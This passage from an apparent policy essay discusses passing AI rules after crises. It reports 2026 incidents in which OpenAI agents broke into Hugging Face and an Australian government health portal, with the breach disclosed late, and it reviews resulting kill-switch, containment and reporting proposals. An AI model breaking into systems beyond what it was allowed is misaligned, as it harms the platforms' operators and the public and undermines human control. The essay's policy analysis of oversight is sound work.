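A third strategy is to draft a strict rule now and wait for an event that makes it possible to pass. Chatham House, a British foreign affairs institute, finds that crises can make it possible to pass reforms that opponents had blocked, but mostly through institutions that already exist. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries already had the expertise and legal powers to act. After the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, which infected more than 200,000 computers in a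 day, Britain reorganised its response to such attacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act. The covid pandemic was far more destructive but also produced little durable international reform.

The AI incidents of 2026 tested this strategy. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within weeks, members of both parties introduced a House bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Representative Suhas Subramanyam instead tried to add rules on containing AI models to an existing bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

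Senators also discussed making developers pay for damage, which the Republican Josh Hawley put as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). But they disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead. Republicans had already blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills, and on 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord instead. By the start of December, Congress had not enacted any of these proposals.

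California did pass laws on AI auditors and automated dismissals that September. The incidents may have helped, but they can't have started the effort, because the legislature had passed its first bill on automated dismissals in 2025.

Australia offers clearer evidence that a shock can lead to binding rules. An OpenAI agent broke into a government health statistics portal in June, and OpenAI didn't tell the government until September. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a new regulator, mandatory reporting of AI security breaches and independent evaluation of the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The newspaper had reported in *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) that the new laws may start in 2027.

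It is too early to say that the shock failed in the United States. Congress took almost two years after the collapse of Lehman Brothers to pass its main banking reform, the Dodd-Frank Act. In an exit poll cited by Hendrix (2026) in *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*, 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, though some of them were probably thinking about electricity bills.

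The bigger difficulty for limits on delegation is that legislators respond to the particular shock that occurs. Most of the proposals concern how developers test, secure and contain AI agents, and would not help someone whose disability claim an AI system had wrongly refused. A scandal like the one at the Dutch tax authority would be more useful in prompting limits on delegation, but no one can control when one happens.

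A law written in a hurry may also be badly drafted, and it will reflect the interests of whoever helps write it. After the 2008 financial crisis, richer countries wrote most of the new financial rules, and poorer countries had little say. Benefit claimants could easily be in the same position. Having a draft ready reduces both risks, particularly if claimants' representatives helped write it and some offices have already tried it.

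### A first rule that speeds up the next one

A government could combine these strategies by passing a modest rule that contains conditions for its own tightening. One model comes from banking, where regulators introduced a scoring system after 2008. A large bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital.

A benefits law could similarly let AI refuse claims only while officials catch enough of its mistakes. Suppose an inspector slips 200 wrong refusals into an office's files each quarter, and the office loses its permission to let AI refuse claims if officials catch fewer than 150. An office whose officials typically catch 80 percent would fail by bad luck about once in 30 tests, while one whose officials catch half would practically always fail. The stricter rule would then apply within months, without a new vote.

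How well such a trigger works depends on its threshold. Under Anthropic's draft bill, as Lau and colleagues describe it, the government could ask a court to block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, came from one of a few specified dangers, and threatened to kill or seriously injure over 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. A threshold that high might never be met in time. Agencies would lobby for a lenient threshold in the benefits law too, and they might learn to recognise the inspector's files.

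Mandatory publication of data would help even without a trigger. The Dutch regulator fined Uber in August 2026 for conduct that had ended in 2022. The delay was partly because outsiders had to work out how Uber's system made decisions. If agencies had to publish how many planted errors their reviewers caught, campaigners could have usable evidence after a year. Much of what the public knows about automation comes from companies that choose to disclose it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that what is known about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

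Fixed review dates are riskier, because opponents can prepare for them too, as they did for the EU's review of its emissions cap. The outcome also depends on what happens if legislators do nothing. If the permission to let AI refuse claims expires after three years, its supporters have to win a vote to keep it, and limits take effect if they lose. Three years would be soon enough even for an office delegating decisions at a fifth of Anthropic's speed, which would have delegated a little over 60 percent of them by then. But legislators can postpone a deadline, as the EU did with Article 14.

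The most useful addition may be a minimum number of human decisions. If officials had to decide a random fifth of claims themselves, the office would keep about six experienced officials, who could rebuild the full staff in less than two years instead of almost four. Their decisions would also be a benchmark for the AI system's. The minimum would cost about €260,000 a year more than having officials review the same claims. A finance ministry would notice that software could decide them for €20,000, so the minimum would need to be in law, where an agency couldn't quietly drop it.
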